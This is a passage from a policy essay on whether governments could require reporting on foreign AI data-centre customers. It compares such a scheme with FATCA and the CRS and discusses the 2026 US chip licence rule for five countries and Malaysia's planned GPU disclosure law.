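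A government that can't get records from a haven may be able to get them from the operator's parent company. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, and the company refused to hand over those stored on a server in Ireland. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data it possesses or controls, wherever the data is stored.

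The same principle could reach billing records in the American branch, even if confidential computing hid the customer's code.

Under the CLOUD Act, however, officials need a warrant or other legal process aimed at a particular customer, so they must already have a reason to ask about the French company. The CRS exists largely because tax authorities often have no such reason. Congress would have to pass another law to require routine reports from foreign branches, and those reports would go only to the American government unless it agreed to share them. A haven could also forbid the branch to disclose its records, which would leave the operator unable to obey both governments.

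None of this reaches the local operator, which has no American parent.

### How FATCA reached foreign banks

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010 to find Americans who hid money abroad. The act put pressure on banks that had no American parent. If a foreign bank refuses to report its American customers, anyone who pays it certain kinds of American income, such as dividends or interest, must withhold 30% of the payment for the US government.

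The law also covers cases where a host country forbids the bank to report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a participating bank must then ask the customer for a waiver, and if it can't get one, it must close the account or move it elsewhere. Normally every financial institution in a corporate group has to take part or qualify for an exemption, so a bank can't put its secretive customers in one subsidiary while the others keep their access to American markets.

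Governments later softened this rule by agreement. The Finnish agreement, which appears in Law Insider's *Special Rules Regarding Related Entities and Branches That Are Nonparticipating Financial Institutions*, covers a Finnish bank with a branch in a country that prevents the branch from complying. The bank still counts as compliant if it treats the branch as a non-participant and meets certain other conditions, but the branch can still face the 30% tax.

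Many of these agreements also let banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the United States. The OECD modelled the CRS on this arrangement. This two-step route therefore grew out of a penalty on banks whose host governments were not always willing to cooperate, even though it seems to depend on their cooperation.

A cloud version of FATCA could bar every company in a group from buying advanced chips if one of the group's data centres doesn't report. This would be a serious threat to an operator with sites in 20 countries. A local company with a single data centre has less to lose, particularly if it already has its chips. A bank that refuses to report under FATCA loses some of its American interest every year, but 8,000 installed H100s would keep working after the supplier cut off their owner. The pressure would build only slowly, as newer chips made the old ones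 uncompetitive.

### Tying chips to membership

Heim and colleagues consider applying this pressure to countries as well as companies. Under their "club approach", a country would have access to the most advanced chips only if it adopted the oversight scheme. They compare this with banking, where a country that ignores international standards against money laundering can find it harder to use the American banking system.

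A club of this kind would help with three of the four situations in the table. The haven would have to require reports from foreign branches and local operators, and it would risk its chip supply if it hid what its machines did. Membership alone would not give the newly formed company a foreign home state, so the club would also need a common test for determining a company's home state.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that export limits could do considerable harm to the American chip industry, and that the approach works only while the United States and its allies keep their lead in making advanced chips. They also mention rewards, such as linking participation to funding from global and regional banks.

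### The five-country licence

The American rule of November 2026 contains part of such a system, alongside its limits on computing for Chinese companies. Since 19 November, anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, has needed a licence from BIS. The requirement also covers related software and technology.

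WilmerHale explains that this licence depends on the destination, whatever the chips are for. A Malaysian operator that bought 8,000 H100s for the French company would need one even if it had no Chinese customers. BIS says it requires the licence because these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted. According to National Law Review, the four Asian countries had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China.

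BIS will judge applications case by case. It will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A host government can therefore improve its companies' chances by cooperating, which is the central idea of a club. But the cooperation concerns American export controls, and the host does not have to collect reports on ordinary customers or send them to France.

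The commerce secretary may also add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, so an operator that moved its next data centre out of Malaysia might still end up needing a licence. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption that BIS will approve licences for the Emirates, and Holland & Knight note an exception for transactions that involve only approved entities. Terms like these suggest that governments can already negotiate access to chips.

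Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the five-country licence, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips and the parties involved. An American cloud company could equip a Malaysian branch without this licence, while a French cloud company in Malaysia would need one. Other governments may see that as an advantage for American business, which would make them less willing to treat the rule as the start of a shared scheme. WilmerHale stresses that American data centres abroad have no such exemption from the separate limits on Chinese customers.

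The Bureau of Industry and Security also says that it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. It will consider these measures against such countries:

- restrictions on their exports to the United States;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status in the American export-control system.

Foreign companies and people involved in evasion could face the trade blacklist, known as the Entity List, or temporary export bans.

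Import restrictions could be the most powerful of these, because they would hurt industries unrelated to data centres. FATCA also threatened something that banks valued more than the secrecy they gave up. However, BIS has promised only to consider such measures, and a host that declined to tell France about the French company would not be helping anyone evade an American rule.

### What Malaysia will ask its data centres

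Malaysia shows that a host government can respond quickly to pressure but may at first know little about its data centres. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a planned law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and their imported graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI accelerator). The government also wants to know where each data centre is and who operates it. Of the 117 projects it has approved, 55 are running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

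That day the minister also said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If companies bought GPUs for their own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

The United States released its rule a few days later. By 18 November, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix and the minister was telling operators to obey the American restrictions. CNA puts investment in Malaysian data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Investors can't move a data centre the way a depositor can move savings out of Mauritius in a day, so a country with a large data-centre industry has a great deal to lose if its chip supply stops.

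Later in the month, the minister told a newspaper that the planned disclosure would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, a narrower scope than it first appeared to have. He also said his ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. It intends to collect customer information over time. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst at MBSB Research, who found the gap understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most operators had promised them confidentiality. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027.

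Electricity figures alone can't confirm the number of chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns. The minister has not said whether operators must provide serial numbers or let inspectors in.

On 1 December he told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of companies that import Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Under the CRS, the host collects the data and sends it abroad, whereas Malaysia is asking a foreign government for the names it would need to start collecting. BIS may well have many of them, since it will receive licence applications for some shipments and monthly reports on others.

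Malaysia would then have an inventory of machines, and perhaps later a list of some customers. It has offered to give American officials information about particular sites on request. Nobody has proposed that it send anything to the home governments of other customers, so a report on the French company would not reach the French government.

### If the United States changes its mind

A scheme that relies on chip supply depends heavily on American policy, which has changed often. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after four months. It issued a rule on companies owned by blacklisted companies in September 2025 and suspended it within six weeks. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November 2026 rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it. A haven might reasonably wait for the next change.

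Other governments can't easily apply the same pressure. France doesn't control the supply of Nvidia chips to Malaysia, so it would need American help to make Malaysia report on French companies. The United States has shown more interest in Chinese companies.

Chinese chips weaken the pressure further. The Malaysian minister told operators that the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips and that "other chips are fine". A data centre full of Huawei accelerators would therefore fall outside Malaysia's planned disclosure. The United States has warned since May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips may break its export rules, but that warning means less to an operator that doesn't intend to buy from Nvidia. The effect depends on how many good chips Chinese companies can make and are willing to export.

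### Sovereignty and shared interest

China's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" would apply here too, since an order to a parent company or a condition on chips can impose reporting on a country that hasn't agreed to it. Even close allies have fought over such demands. The European Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues expect that an American duty to report on foreign cloud customers would raise similar disputes, so they suggest sending the reports to the customer's own government.

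Tax authorities could appeal to a common interest. When it published the standard, the OECD (2014) called offshore evasion "a serious problem for jurisdictions all over the world", including small and developing countries. Governments disagree much more about the dangers of AI. Heim and colleagues warn that some governments may offer looser rules to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. Countries that build up their own computing capacity may also be less interested in common rules.

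The best reply is that many tax havens had no interest of their own in exchanging data either. The Ghana Revenue Authority's *List of Participating Jurisdictions Under the CRS MCAA* (2025) includes the Bahamas, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. None of the three taxes personal income, so they gain no revenue from learning about their residents' accounts abroad, yet they send data to other countries. Pressure from the large economies, including threats to blacklist uncooperative jurisdictions, probably explains much of this.

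Those economies also made it harder for one haven to profit from another's cooperation. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council* says that a single standard in all financial centres will ensure "a level playing field". According to the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings*, its Global Forum asked every member except developing countries without a financial centre to commit to the standard. A computing scheme could similarly begin with the countries that host large clusters. There are fewer of these countries than financial centres, and another country can't join them quickly, because a large cluster needs buildings, electricity and chips.

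This reply is convincing that havens can change, but less convincing about how long they take. Seven years passed between FATCA and the first CRS exchanges in 2017. The lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* is that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 2,200 in seven years. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would then take about 4.6 × 10²¹, which a single H100 could perform in four and a half months at 40% utilisation. The trend may not last that long, but a reporting threshold set today could be almost useless if a haven held out for seven years.

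Apart from the United States, the large economies were also united on tax in a way they are not on computing. The United States has never joined the CRS. It receives data on Americans' foreign accounts under FATCA and gives its partners less in return. It also hosts more AI computing than any other country. If the French company rented its 8,000 chips in Texas, France would be asking for a report from the US government, whose chip supply was supposed to make other countries cooperate.
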